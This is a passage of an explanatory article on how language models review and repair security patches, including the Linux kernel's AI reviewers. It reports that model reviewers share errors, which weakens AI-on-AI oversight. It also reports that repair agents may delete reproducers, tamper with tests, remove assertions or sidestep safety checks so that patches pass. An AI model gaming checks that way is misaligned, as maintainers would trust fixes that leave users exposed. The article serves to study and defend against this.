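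In the closest experiment, which was small and preliminary, Liu and Gao tested deepseek-chat on 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes, 11 with notes, and only 5 or 6 when the same notes were presented as a checklist to work through. It called more functions safe after working through every item on the checklist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also examines systematic biases that arise when prompts ask reviewers for explanations and fixes. Asking for reasons may therefore change the verdict as well as the accompanying text.

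### A second model often makes the same mistake

An obvious safeguard is to have another model check the first. How much this helps depends on how often both miss the same thing. If each model misses a share p of defects and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model misses 20 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, r is 0 and the second model catches most of what the first one missed:

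| Correlation between misses (r) | Defects both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.77 | 16.3% | 18% |

The last value comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research cited in the paper typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These errors were in probability forecasts, not missed defects, so the table illustrates the problem but does not estimate it for patch review.

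Choosing better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. This was more common among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy.

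Evidence from code review is less direct but supports the same conclusion. On CRBugBench, setups with several agents improved bug detection by 4.7 percent at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8 percent at 1.1 times the cost. Yang, He and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 5 with each of the other models. In each comparison, the bugs that only the other model caught made up at most about 1.2 percent of all the bugs, so running one of those models alongside Opus 5 would have added very little.

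Opus 5 alone found 71.9 percent of the bugs, and Opus 5 and human reviews together found 82.1 percent. This gain partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, so human review automatically scores 100 percent on that half. Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the other half, and the average of the two scores is 82.1 percent.

Models that check explanations can also accept a false one because it reads well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that models tended to endorse wrong answers when they did too little work of their own. The strong judges worked through the problem independently in almost every case they got right. With a weaker pair of models, human or model reviewers of the transcripts attributed 30 to 75 percent of the correct rejections to luck. The study also compared code with visual puzzles.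 An invented rule for a puzzle soon fails on one of the several worked examples it must fit, but an invented account of what a program does can easily convince a judge that never runs the program.

A second check can still help if it is narrower. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check each note in a separate request, then judge the function with the refuted notes marked as refuted. In 300 pairs it had not seen in the study, its detection rate for vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 54 to 66 percent. The same model checked the notes and judged the functions, so the gain did not come from using a second model that misses different things. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78 to 84 percent, which could be chance.

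Telling the model in the original prompt to treat assurances as unverified was less reliable. Detection rose from 64 to 82 percent on the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 percent on a new set, an increase that could be due to chance. AUTOSEL's models vote on the same question about the same patch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate check of each claim would be.

### People's explanations are flawed too

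Model-written justifications should be compared with real human ones, which are often incomplete. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding that about 44 percent of commit messages omit either what changed or why. The human message for the swap patch left out the new order of steps on waking. But in both cases the information is missing, not false. A reviewer can easily notice a missing reason and ask for it, whereas a model will usually supply a reason, which may be false.

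Newer models make fewer mistakes of some kinds. Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model in February 2026, identified 47.7 percent of CRBugBench's public bugs in its first five comments, and Opus 5, the leading one in July, identified 71.9 percent. SecPRBench shows a similar improvement in diagnosing vulnerabilities.

Part of the gain on CRBugBench comes from longer reviews. Opus 5 made about six comments per review and Opus 4.6 made about two. If only the first comment counts, the score rises from about 36 to 42 percent. The test does not measure whether the additional comments were true, so it cannot show that the newer model makes fewer false claims overall.

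A false reason can also lead a reader to the right code. The best evidence comes from Liu and Gao's false alarms, which pointed to the operation that the patch had changed. Given these, deepseek-chat found the check more often than when a true note had listed it. Those readers were models, though, and the researchers had chosen the location. In SecPRBench, most reports that missed the vulnerability still described a problem in an affected file. A maintainer who uses such a report as a starting point may find the real bug. But accepting the report's diagnosis in the curl example would lead the maintainer to add a call to free memory that the program already frees too early.

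## How can a reviewer tell whether a security fix works?

A reviewer can run a repaired program, so they don't have to judge the repair by its explanation. Deciding what to run is the hard part, because a patch can stop the reported attack, pass all the project's tests and come with a correct diagnosis, and still leave the vulnerability in place.

### A convincing fix that left a hole

plexus-utils is a library that Java build tools use for, among other things, unpacking archives. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, trace one of its vulnerabilities through two fixes. The library combined each file name in an archive with the target directory and wrote the file to the resulting path. An attacker could name a file `../escape.txt`, where `../` means the directory above, and so place it outside the target directory. In 2016 the project added a check. Slightly simplified,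 the patch reads:

```
 File f = FileUtils.resolveFile(dir, entryName);
+if (!f.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath()))
+    throw new IOException("entry is outside the target directory");
 ...
 new FileOutputStream(f);
```

Suppose a model justified the patch like this:

> The old code never checked where a file would be written. `resolveFile` resolves any `../` to find the file's real location, and the new check rejects any path that does not start with the path of the target directory. The check runs before the library opens the file, so an archive can no longer write outside the target.

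The diagnosis is right, and the patch puts the check in the right place. It blocks both `../escape.txt` and `../../escape.txt`. But `startsWith` compares characters, not directories. If the target is `/tmp/x/target`, a file named `../target_EVIL/f` resolves to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. That path starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so the check accepts it and the library writes the file outside the target directory.

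In 2025, more than nine years after the first fix, the project closed this gap by comparing each path with the target path plus a separator (`/tmp/x/target/`). Repeating the reported attack could not have revealed the gap, because the first fix stops that attack.

### How repairs fail

The reproducer for the naming driver sends a 200-byte name. Each of these changes would stop it, but none is a good repair:

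| Change to the driver | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| Enlarge the buffer from 32 to 200 bytes | A 255-byte name overwrites 55 bytes |
| Check the length here, but not in a second function that copies names the same way | An attacker can use the second function |
| Delete the call to `memcpy` | The driver reports success but no longer stores any name |
| Refuse names of 32 bytes or more | A 32-byte name fits, and the driver used to accept it |

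Enlarging the buffer hides the failure without correcting the mistake that caused it. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that automated repair tools hide failures like this in real projects. Some patches allocated far more memory than the program needed, and others deleted an assertion, a built-in check that stops the program when something is wrong.

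In the Python interpreter, a program could delete a required attribute from a class and then crash the interpreter by creating an object of that class. One tool added a test for a null pointer in the function that crashed. Python's developers instead changed the code that creates the object so that it cannot create an invalid one. With the tool's patch, invalid objects can still exist and may cause problems elsewhere.

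When a fix covers only one of several paths, as in the second row of the table, the reviewer needs to search similar code. *ContraFix* (2026) recommends looking for sibling functions that change the same fields or apply the same rule about a file format. People leave such gaps too. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete fixes in the Python projects PyYAML, Pillow and Django that later needed their own CVEs.

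A repair can also remove insecure code without adding a secure replacement. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, gave seven open-weight models 21 short programs, each with one well-known vulnerability, and scored 131 repairs. Of these, 77 percent succeeded, and 16 percent removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one (about 21 of the 30 failures). For example, a repair might delete a call to MD5, a hash function too weak for passwords, and store the password as plain text. A scanner that looks for MD5 would then report the program as clean.

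These figures are approximate, because Rashidi scored the repairs only by searching for text patterns. A secure replacement that the pattern did not anticipate would count as missing, and a secure replacement used wrongly would count as a success. He concludes that models do best when they can swap one library call for another and worst when they have to add a check. The results only partly support this. The models repaired 27 of 28 cases of SQL injection, where the fix is usually a swap, and only 6 of 13 path traversals, the type of flaw in plexus-utils. But they properly replaced MD5 in only 13 of 21 cases, although that is also a swap.

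The most common failure in the tests by Yu and colleagues was a patch that broke legitimate behaviour. In PHP, `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one, but a mistake in the handling of mixed types made the interpreter crash. One tool's patch stopped the crash by making the function report an error for such mixed arguments instead of returning the list of numbers.

The researchers classified the failures of 1,250 patches that had stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests but failed stricter ones. Of these, 680 (54 percent) broke documented behaviour, 515 (41 percent) changed the wrong function and 55 had coding problems. They counted any function other than the one the developers had changed as wrong, so some of the 515 patches may have made the change in a sensible place and failed for another reason.

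### How many repairs survive each check

Three studies tested repairs with increasingly strict checks. Meta (2025) tested several models on AutoPatchBench, a set of C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, and had experts examine the patches from one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Yu and colleagues ran three repair tools on 209 vulnerabilities, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Iranmanesh and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to repair 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects.

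| Study | Repairs that had passed so far | Next check | Repairs that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 73 built and stopped the crash | Ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Meta | 44 | Comparison with the official fix | 12 |
| Meta | 12 | Security experts | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,952 stopped the exploit and passed existing tests | Tests that the maintainers wrote for their own fix | 1,702 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 99 stopped the first attack | An agent looks for another attack | 58 |
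| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 98 final patches passed human review | Hidden attacks that the official fix stops | 76 |

The last row counts patches after the tool repaired the gaps its own attacks revealed, so it does not continue from the row above.

Meta's results were the worst and were similar for all the models it tried. Patches stopped the crash for about 60 percent of the vulnerabilities, but only 5 to 11 percent had a patch that also passed the comparison. This is partly because the simple patch generator could change only a function on the list of calls leading to the crash, and the mistake was often elsewhere.

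The models in all three sets of results are now old or small. The best current models probably do better, but these studies do not show how much better.

### Building the program and running its tests

A successful build shows that the patch is valid code that fits the rest of the program, but not that a new check will run. Yu and colleagues examined a patch for the compiler project LLVM that added a size to an offset and then tested whether the sum was larger than the offset. The test was supposed to detect an overflow, where the sum becomes too large for its type and wraps around to a negative number. But the C++ standard does not define what happens when a signed number overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test. An explanation that cited this line as proof of safety would look correct to anyone who read only the source code.

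Existing tests show that the behaviour they cover still works, but developers usually wrote them before anyone knew about the vulnerability. For example, the patch that broke `range(9.9, '0')` in PHP passed all of the project's roughly 18,700 tests.

Some tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, so Iranmanesh and colleagues count a failure against a patch only if a new comparison with the original program supports doing so.

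Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal a new security hole that a patch introduces. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such holes in patches for more than 20,000 issues in Python projects from the SWE-bench collection, mostly ordinary bugs and requests rather than vulnerabilities. They checked the files before and after each patch with three static analysers, which search code for insecure patterns without running it. If at least two analysers reported something new in the same file, one of the researchers reviewed the findings by hand.

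Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while developers introduced 12 when they solved the same issues. On the 2,294 issues in the test set, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and developers introduced 2. These last two counts are too small to rank GPT-5.4 nano against developers, but they don't show the large difference found with Llama.

The counts also depend heavily on a few patches. OpenHands, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced 44 vulnerabilities, and 35 of them came from three issues. Because two analysers had to agree on a file, the study probably missed some vulnerabilities in both human and model patches. It also examined the models' patches before any human review, so it does not show how many of these vulnerabilities would have reached users.

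The most useful findings for a reviewer are that insecure patches tended to change more files, and that most of the vulnerabilities in Llama's patches came from issues that lacked code examples, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the bug.

### Replaying the attack before and after the patch

A reproducer is stronger evidence because it tests the vulnerability itself. The reviewer has to run it on both the unpatched and patched versions. If it triggers the bug only on the unpatched version, the patch stops that attack. If it triggers the bug on neither, the test doesn't show whether the patch works.

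Even a silent run after the patch can mislead. For the naming driver, the reproducer may lack permission to open the device. The patched kernel may not include a memory checker, in which case it could overwrite 168 bytes without logging anything. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore give every run one of three results:

- **Reproduced:** the attack ran and had its harmful effect.
- **Blocked:** the attack ran and had no harmful effect.
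- **Inconclusive:** the build failed, the run timed out, or something else prevented a proper test.

Only a "blocked" result counts in favour of a patch. Without the third result, a tool that broke the test setup could appear to have repaired the program.

An agent can also tamper with the evidence. A patching agent could pass the test by deleting the reproducer, and an attacking agent could weaken the program to make its attack succeed. The researchers restore the reproducers after each of the patching agent's turns and the program's source code after each of the attacking agent's turns.

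Wang and colleagues used replay as their only measure of success, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, the best of 12 models repaired 5 of 23 Python vulnerabilities, and the models repaired about 7 percent on average. Most failed attempts changed the wrong part of the code, and many others were not valid patches because the models got the format wrong. Incomplete fixes were less common than either. The low scores are therefore little help in estimating how often a patch that applies and looks reasonable leaves the code vulnerable.

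In July 2026, Google connected its repair agent CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source projects for free (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). CodeMender considers several possible causes before it writes a patch. Google then automatically checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash on replay and passes the project's existing tests. During the beta, Google engineers also review each patch before it goes to the maintainers.

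Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches fail later. Yu and colleagues tested older tools and found that 42 percent of the patches that passed the same kinds of check failed the maintainers' new tests. CodeMender may do much better, but Google would need evidence of that before it could safely drop the engineers' review.

### Looking for attacks that still work

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes or memory errors. It can find variants of an attack that nobody has written down.

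Random testing works almost at once on the naming driver. The length is a single byte, and 223 of its 256 possible values overflow the original buffer. If somebody enlarges the buffer to 200 bytes, 55 values still overflow it, so a few dozen random messages would almost certainly show that the repair is incomplete.

plexus-utils is much harder. A name made of random bytes has a chance of 1 in 256⁹, or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, of starting with the nine characters `../target`. Good fuzzers don't rely on pure chance, because they keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them. But writing a file to the wrong place causes no crash, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss the attack even if it stumbled on it.

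A fuzzer can also spend most of its time on code unrelated to the patch, because ordinary fuzzing tries to cover as much of a program as possible. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 213 repair tasks in C and C++, criticises Meta's benchmark for relying on a single campaign of this kind. PatchBench adds attacks from directed fuzzing, which concentrates on the vulnerable code.

The tool P2Patch uses an agent to attack each repair on purpose. It works in five steps:

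1. One agent turns the report of a vulnerability into a working attack on the original program.
2. A second agent writes a patch that stops this attack.
3. The first agent attacks the patched program and looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability.
4. If a new attack works when the tool runs it, the second agent has to improve the patch so that it stops this attack as well.
5. The agents repeat steps 3 and 4 up to four times. At the end, the tool replays all the attacks and tests the program's normal behaviour.

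The first agent found a new attack in 41 of 101 runs, and 68 new attacks in total. The patches did not become clearly harder to attack over successive rounds. The agent found a new attack in 41 percent of runs in the first round, 37 percent in the second, 53 percent in the third and 50 percent in the fourth, which only eight runs reached. In four runs, it was still finding attacks when it reached the limit. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that this attacker failed within this limit.

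The 41 percent figure may be somewhat too high. The tool rejects an attack that repeats an earlier command, but it doesn't check whether a new command attacks by a different route or is the same attack written differently. Either way, the attack worked on a program that had passed the earlier check.

To find out whether the attacks lead to better repairs, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 324 further attacks that the official fixes stop and kept them hidden from the agents. P2Patch's patches stopped an average of 84.7 percent of the hidden attacks per vulnerability. Patches that the same model wrote in one attempt, without a working attack, stopped 78.1 percent. P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on 3 and equally well on 81. It cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt.

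Most of the gain came from attacking the patch once it was written. Giving the model a working attack before it wrote the patch, and requiring the patch to stop that attack, made no statistically clear difference. A working attack is therefore more useful for rejecting bad patches than for producing thorough ones.

### Comparing behaviour with a trusted fix

If an official fix exists, a reviewer can check whether the new patch makes the program behave the same way, for example by running the tests that maintainers wrote for their fix. A reproducer only shows whether `range(9.9, '0')` crashes, but PHP's new test also lists the ten numbers the function should return.

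Meta compares the two patched programs while they run. Its script finds the closest function that leads to both patches, runs both versions on many inputs from fuzzing, and compares the function's arguments, return values and local variables. It runs each input three times so that it can ignore values that change by chance.

This comparison rejected 32 of the 39 bad patches that had survived fuzzing, but accepted the other 7 along with all 5 good ones. By this measure, Llama 4 Maverick repaired 12 of 113 vulnerabilities (11 percent), while the experts counted 5 repairs (4 percent).

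The maintainers' tests miss bad patches too. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that had passed these tests and found 172 that got around a safety check instead of fixing the bug. These and the 1,250 earlier failures make up 48 percent of the patches that had stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests. Not all of them left the program open to attack. The PHP patch, for instance, stopped the crash but broke the function.

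Comparing programs' behavior can also lead a reviewer to reject a good repair. A naming driver that shortens a 200-byte name to 32 bytes is as safe as one that refuses it, although the two behave differently. Whether shortening is acceptable depends on what the driver's users expect. The benchmark in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) had five tests that rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised the five models' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points.

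Comparing the text of two patches is a poor way to tell whether a security fix works, just as it is for backports. *PatchEval* (2025) reports that official fixes often contain unrelated changes.

An official fix may have gaps, and a patch that behaves exactly like it would have the same ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 vulnerabilities and found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of them. They chose these attacks by hand, so some maintainers might not count all of them as part of the original vulnerability. But projects later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix.

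A newly discovered vulnerability has no official fix to compare with. The reviewer can still compare the patched program with the unpatched one on harmless inputs, as *PatchBench* does, and pay special attention to inputs near the limit. For the naming driver, six lengths are enough to expose three of the four bad repairs:

| Length of name | Correct result after the patch | Bad repair that gives a different result |
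|---|---|---|
| 0 bytes | Same as before | None |
| 31 bytes | Same as before | Deleting `memcpy` |
| 32 bytes | Same as before | Deleting `memcpy`, or refusing names of 32 bytes or more |
| 33 bytes | Refused | Enlarging the buffer, or deleting `memcpy` |
| 200 bytes | Refused | Enlarging the buffer, or deleting `memcpy` |
| 255 bytes | Refused | Enlarging the buffer, or deleting `memcpy` |

The fourth leaves a second function unchecked, which no test of this function can reveal. The reviewer has to search the driver for other places that copy names.

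### What people catch by reading the patch

According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a patch can pass replay, existing tests and fuzzing even though the defect can still be reached by another path. The paper describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the current number of vulnerabilities.

The evidence on the reliability of manual review is mixed. Meta's experts rejected 7 of the 12 patches that had passed every automated check. In the P2Patch study, two reviewers examined each patch separately, without knowing which model or setup had produced it. They rejected only 1 of the 99 final patches, but 22 of the 98 they accepted failed to stop at least one hidden attack.

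Meta's experts compared each patch with the official fix, which showed them what a complete repair looked like. The P2Patch reviewers instead had a list of things to look for, such as unintended changes, weakened security code, deleted tests and new risks. The list did not include looking for another way to carry out the original attack. A reviewer who has checked a patch for signs of damage but has not tried to defeat it should not assume that the vulnerability is fixed.

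In an informal trial that Kroah-Hartman described to The Register (quoted by PC Gamer), he gave a model what he called "a really stupid prompt", and it reported 60 problems with a patch for each. About two-thirds of the patches were right. The rest were wrong, though he said they still pointed to "a relatively real problem".

That is roughly 40 good patches and 20 that would have needed more work or a different fix. PC Gamer does not report how he checked them. If he relied mainly on reading, some of the 40 may have gaps like those the P2Patch reviewers missed. The trial suggests that a bad patch can still be worth a maintainer's time if the maintainer treats it as a bug report rather than a repair.

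### What a proof can settle

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody runs, whereas a proof covers every input that fits its assumptions. For the patched naming driver, a short proof shows that the copy stays inside the buffer:

1. `len` comes from one unsigned byte, so 0 ≤ `len` ≤ 255.
2. The new check returns early if `len` > 32, so 0 ≤ `len` ≤ 32 when the program reaches `memcpy`.
3. `memcpy` writes exactly `len` bytes, starting at the first byte of `dev->name`.
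4. `dev->name` has room for 32 bytes, so the copy never writes past its end.

The same argument fails for the driver with the 200-byte buffer, because nothing there stops `len` from being 255.

The proof covers only this function and assumes that `dev` points to a device that still exists. It would also hold for a driver that rejected every name, so somebody still has to test normal use.

Proving that a patched program behaves like a trusted one is much harder. Meta points out that no method can always decide whether two programs behave the same, so its comparison relies on running both. Proofs are most practical for narrow claims, for example that a copy stays within a buffer or a path stays within a directory.

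Even an attempted proof can expose a bad explanation. The justification for the 2016 fix to plexus-utils assumes that any path that starts with the target directory's path lies inside that directory. Most readers would accept this claim in prose without checking it. A proof would have to establish it for every path, and it fails for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which starts with `/tmp/x/target` but lies outside that directory.

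## Do model reviewers help maintainers in daily work?

For Linux 7.0, the kernel's networking maintainers had a language model review every patch they received. By March 2026, a second model reviewer, Sashiko, was reviewing all the patches on the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. Both find real bugs that people have missed. In networking, though, they have so far taken up more of the maintainers' time than they have saved. By April, those maintainers were spending about half their time trying to disprove what the models had written.

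### What the two reviewers do

The older reviewer is a set of instructions, called *review prompts*, by kernel developer Chris Mason. An early introduction to them says they give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, extra context for reviewing kernel code. They work best with semcode, a program that supplies function definitions and shows which functions call which. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, a guide to the networking developers' review service, describes the basic procedure. The model starts in a copy of the kernel's repository, reads Mason's core instructions and searches the newest commit for regressions. A separate file helps it avoid false alarms.

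Ts'o found it interesting that the prompts record invariants (rules that the code relies on) that nobody had documented elsewhere. In the naming driver, for example, a caller might have to lock the device before changing its name. If `demo_set_name()` doesn't mention the lock, a model that reads only this function can't detect the bug when a new caller doesn't take the lock.

In *AI review prompt updates* (January 2026), Mason divided the review into separate tasks so that the model examines a large patch in pieces. He found that this often used less text, which makes the review cheaper, and caught more bugs.

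Roman Gushchin of Google built Sashiko on Mason's prompts. He announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). Google pays for the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Linux Foundation owns the code. Sashiko may send the model related commits, file contents and other parts of the kernel's history along with the patch.

The project's documentation, Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists eleven stages. In the first seven, the model examines the patch with a different question each time:

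| Stage | What the model looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mistakes in the aim or design, including changes that break existing programs |
| 2 | Differences between the code and the patch message, including side effects the message leaves out |
| 3 | Logic errors and mishandled errors along each path through the code |
| 4 | Memory leaks, use-after-free bugs and similar mistakes |
| 5 | Missing locks, and parts of the kernel that wait for each other forever |
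| 6 | Security holes such as buffer overflows |
| 7 | Wrong use of the hardware |

Stage 2 covers omissions like the one in the swap patch's message.

The next three stages filter the findings. Stage 8 merges duplicates. Stage 9 compares the concerns the model raised with those it dismissed. For the naming driver, the security stage might report that `len` could be negative, while stage 3 had already dismissed this because `len` comes from a single unsigned byte. Stage 9 should then recheck the code and drop the finding. Stage 10 checks the remaining findings and estimates how serious they are. Stage 11 then writes a polite email with comments between the lines of the patch, as kernel developers do.

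This is a better design than asking one general question, since a false diagnosis can be caught at several stages. But the public service launched with the same model for both searching and filtering, so a misunderstanding can go uncaught at every stage. Also, none of the listed stages builds or runs the kernel.

At first, Sashiko published its reviews only on a website. Gushchin planned to add email for subsystems that asked for it. Their maintainers could choose whether a review went only to the patch's author, to maintainers or volunteers, or to the whole list.

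### Half of the bugs that people had missed

To measure how many bugs Sashiko finds, Gushchin used 1,000 recent kernel commits with a `Fixes:` line, which identifies the earlier patch that introduced the bug. He did not remove the difficult cases. Sashiko found 53.6 percent of the bugs, up from the low thirties a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributes the improvement to better models, review procedures and prompts for individual subsystems.

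The test is an unfair comparison with human reviewers because it includes only bugs that they let into the kernel. The Linux Foundation calls the result "already above the human level" in some sense for that same reason. Suppose developers submit 100 faulty patches, and human reviewers catch the bugs in 70. Only the other 30 enter the kernel, so only those can later appear in a `Fixes:` line. Sashiko would find about 16 of the 30, but the test can't show how many of the first 70 it would have found. If it found half of them, its total would be 51, compared with 70 for the human reviewers.

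The test is more useful for judging what a second reviewer would add. In the example, Sashiko could reduce the number of bugs entering the kernel from 30 to 14, if somebody believes its reviews and fixes the bugs correctly.

Gushchin points out that no reviewer could reach 100 percent, because some build failures and performance problems are almost impossible to see in the code. But the test contains only bugs already found, and those still hidden may be harder to find. The total also combines security bugs with other bugs, so the 46 percent that Sashiko missed could include many vulnerabilities or few. It is unclear from the announcement whether a review had to diagnose the bug correctly to count as a catch, or only raise a concern about the right code.

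### Three estimates of the false-alarm rate

False alarms are harder to measure, because somebody has to prove that the reported bug does not exist. Gushchin asked other developers for help with better tests, including a set of patches known to be free of bugs. The existing figures are rough:

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | False alarms | Basis for the false-alarm figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason's prompts, early version | 50% of 300 regressions | About 50% | Trial runs on patches waiting for the next release |
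| Mason's prompts in networking, early 2026 | Not given | About 13% of reviews wrong or not worth reporting | Kicinski's reading of internal graphs |
| Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6% of 1,000 bugs | "Well within" 20% | Limited checks by hand |

Kicinski (2026) obtained the networking figure by eye in *netdev development stats for 7.0*. The Linux Foundation adds that most of Sashiko's false alarms are in a grey area. There seems to have been progress since the first version of the prompts, but the figures don't show which of the two current reviewers is more accurate.

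Lorenzo Stoakes, the memory-management reviewer who had complained as ljs about AUTOSEL's pointless picks, wrote the day after the announcement that Sashiko had got "quite a bit wrong" and produced a lot more noise than Mason's prompts did with Claude. He also found it very useful as an additional tool, and was about to fix bugs it had reported in his own patches. He advised against emailing its reviews of memory-management patches until the false-alarm rate came down.

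### How the reviews took up half of the maintainers' time

In February, Kicinski was fairly pleased with the first release cycle in which a model had reviewed every networking patch. The model caught many real problems, especially in error-handling code, which people seldom test. It sometimes misled patch authors, but maintainers tried to read its reviews before passing them on.

Sashiko arrived during the next cycle. In April, Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, wrote that it seemed much better at finding bugs, but that maintainers now spent around 50 percent of their time trying to disprove AI reviews. His estimate isn't a measurement, and it covers only networking. It is still compatible with a false-alarm rate below 20 percent, because the list received about 150 patches on a working day. Suppose that Sashiko comments on one patch in three, one comment in five is false,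 and a maintainer needs half an hour to disprove it:

- patches with comments: 150 / 3 = 50
- false comments: 50 / 5 = 10
- time needed to disprove them: 10 × 0.5 hours = 5 hours a day

The model can suggest without proof that two parts of the kernel might interfere with each other, and the maintainer then has to rule out every way they could.

Sashiko's reviews also include questions about possible problems when its analysis is inconclusive. Kicinski thinks this may be fine while an author is still working on a patch. But once the patch is on the public list, a maintainer may have to answer each question before merging the patch. A count of false alarms might omit these questions because they are not false claims.

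Most of the bugs Sashiko found were real but unrelated to the patch under review. For example, if somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the naming driver, Sashiko might report that another function copies names without checking their length. The bug is serious and well worth reporting, but the person who fixed the spelling may not own the device or understand the driver, so the maintainer has to find somebody who does. The networking developers' own reviewer tries to avoid this by ignoring bugs that predate the patch.

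False findings harm the kernel most when authors act on them. Sashiko published its reviews immediately, and Kicinski saw people respond to them on the list and often change their patches to follow incorrect feedback. In the naming driver, a review might claim that a 32-byte name leaves no room for a terminating zero byte, even though names in this driver don't need one. An author who wants the patch merged may still change `len > sizeof(dev->name)` to `len >= sizeof(dev->name)`. The driver then rejects 32-byte names it used to accept, a regression that can happen without any maintainer believing the claim.

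Kicinski was complaining about the combination of extra work from the reviews and newcomers who can easily produce plausible but incorrect code. He did not intend this as criticism of the tools, and he thanked their developers and the companies that pay for the models.

### Each new version gets different comments

In February, the main frustration with AI reviews was that they change from one run to the next. According to Kicinski, this happens because a model can generate endless possible problems and checks them in a partly random order. It runs out of time or budget before checking them all, and the next run checks others.

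Suppose a series of patches contains four real bugs, and each review has an even chance of finding each one. On average, the first review finds two. The author fixes them and posts a second version, and the second review finds, on average, one of the remaining two. After three reviews, there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one bug is left (1 − 0.875⁴). Every round improves the code, but the author gets new complaints about lines that passed the previous review.

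The averages are consistent with this. In the first cycle with the networking reviewer, the average number of versions per series rose from 1.96 to 2.24, while the average for single patches fell slightly, from 1.37 to 1.32. Kicinski thinks code has become harder to merge because the model catches more problems. In April he added that the developers of some new drivers were struggling to get them accepted because the AI reviews are so thorough.

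He had worried from the start that AI reviews would discourage human ones. In the 7.1 cycle, people from outside the patch author's company reviewed only 42.9 percent of changes, the lowest share he had recorded. The models may have contributed, but the workload had also grown. Compared with version 6.18, the networking maintainers merged 1.6 percent more changes and handled 21 percent more messages, or about 19 percent more messages per change. The number of people who posted with no earlier commits rose from 76 to 107. Newcomers need more help, so human review would probably have become scarcer even without Sashiko.

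Corbet (2026) notes in *Development tools* that Sashiko depends on model time that Google donates. He expects the donations to end at some point, and hopes that kernel developers will still be able to review patches themselves when that happens.

### Adoption and changes

Reviews based on Mason's prompts are now a normal part of work on networking, BPF and some other subsystems. Linux Plumbers Conference (2025) slides show that the networking reviews appear on a web page and among the automatic checks in Patchwork, which the maintainers use to track patches. BPF was already sending AI reviews by email when Gushchin announced Sashiko. Within days of that announcement, according to Corbet, Andrew Morton expected patch authors in memory management to read Sashiko's reviews and respond to them. Stoakes, who works on the same subsystem, was more cautious.

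The disagreement continued into July. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reports that a dispute over Sashiko led Torvalds to declare that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects". He regards AI as a tool, and "clearly a useful one". His statement settled the project's general attitude but did not address the false findings.

The tools' developers responded to the complaints with more specific changes. In April, Gushchin was working on a way to separate old bugs from those a patch introduces. Old bugs would go into a database that maintainers could search by file and subsystem, and Sashiko would remove duplicates. He was concerned that many of the old bugs would then never be fixed, since patch authors are more likely to deal with a bug when it appears in the review of their patch.

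For most bugs, Kicinski's approach is fairer to authors and maintainers. For serious security holes, Gushchin's concern matters more, because a hole stays open if nobody feels responsible for fixing it. Sashiko already estimates severity, so it could put minor old bugs in the database and send serious ones directly to the maintainer. Gushchin suggested letting each subsystem choose.

Gushchin and Kicinski both found that making the model more cautious reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real bugs. Gushchin thinks the solution is a better model, and saw a big improvement when his team moved from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1.

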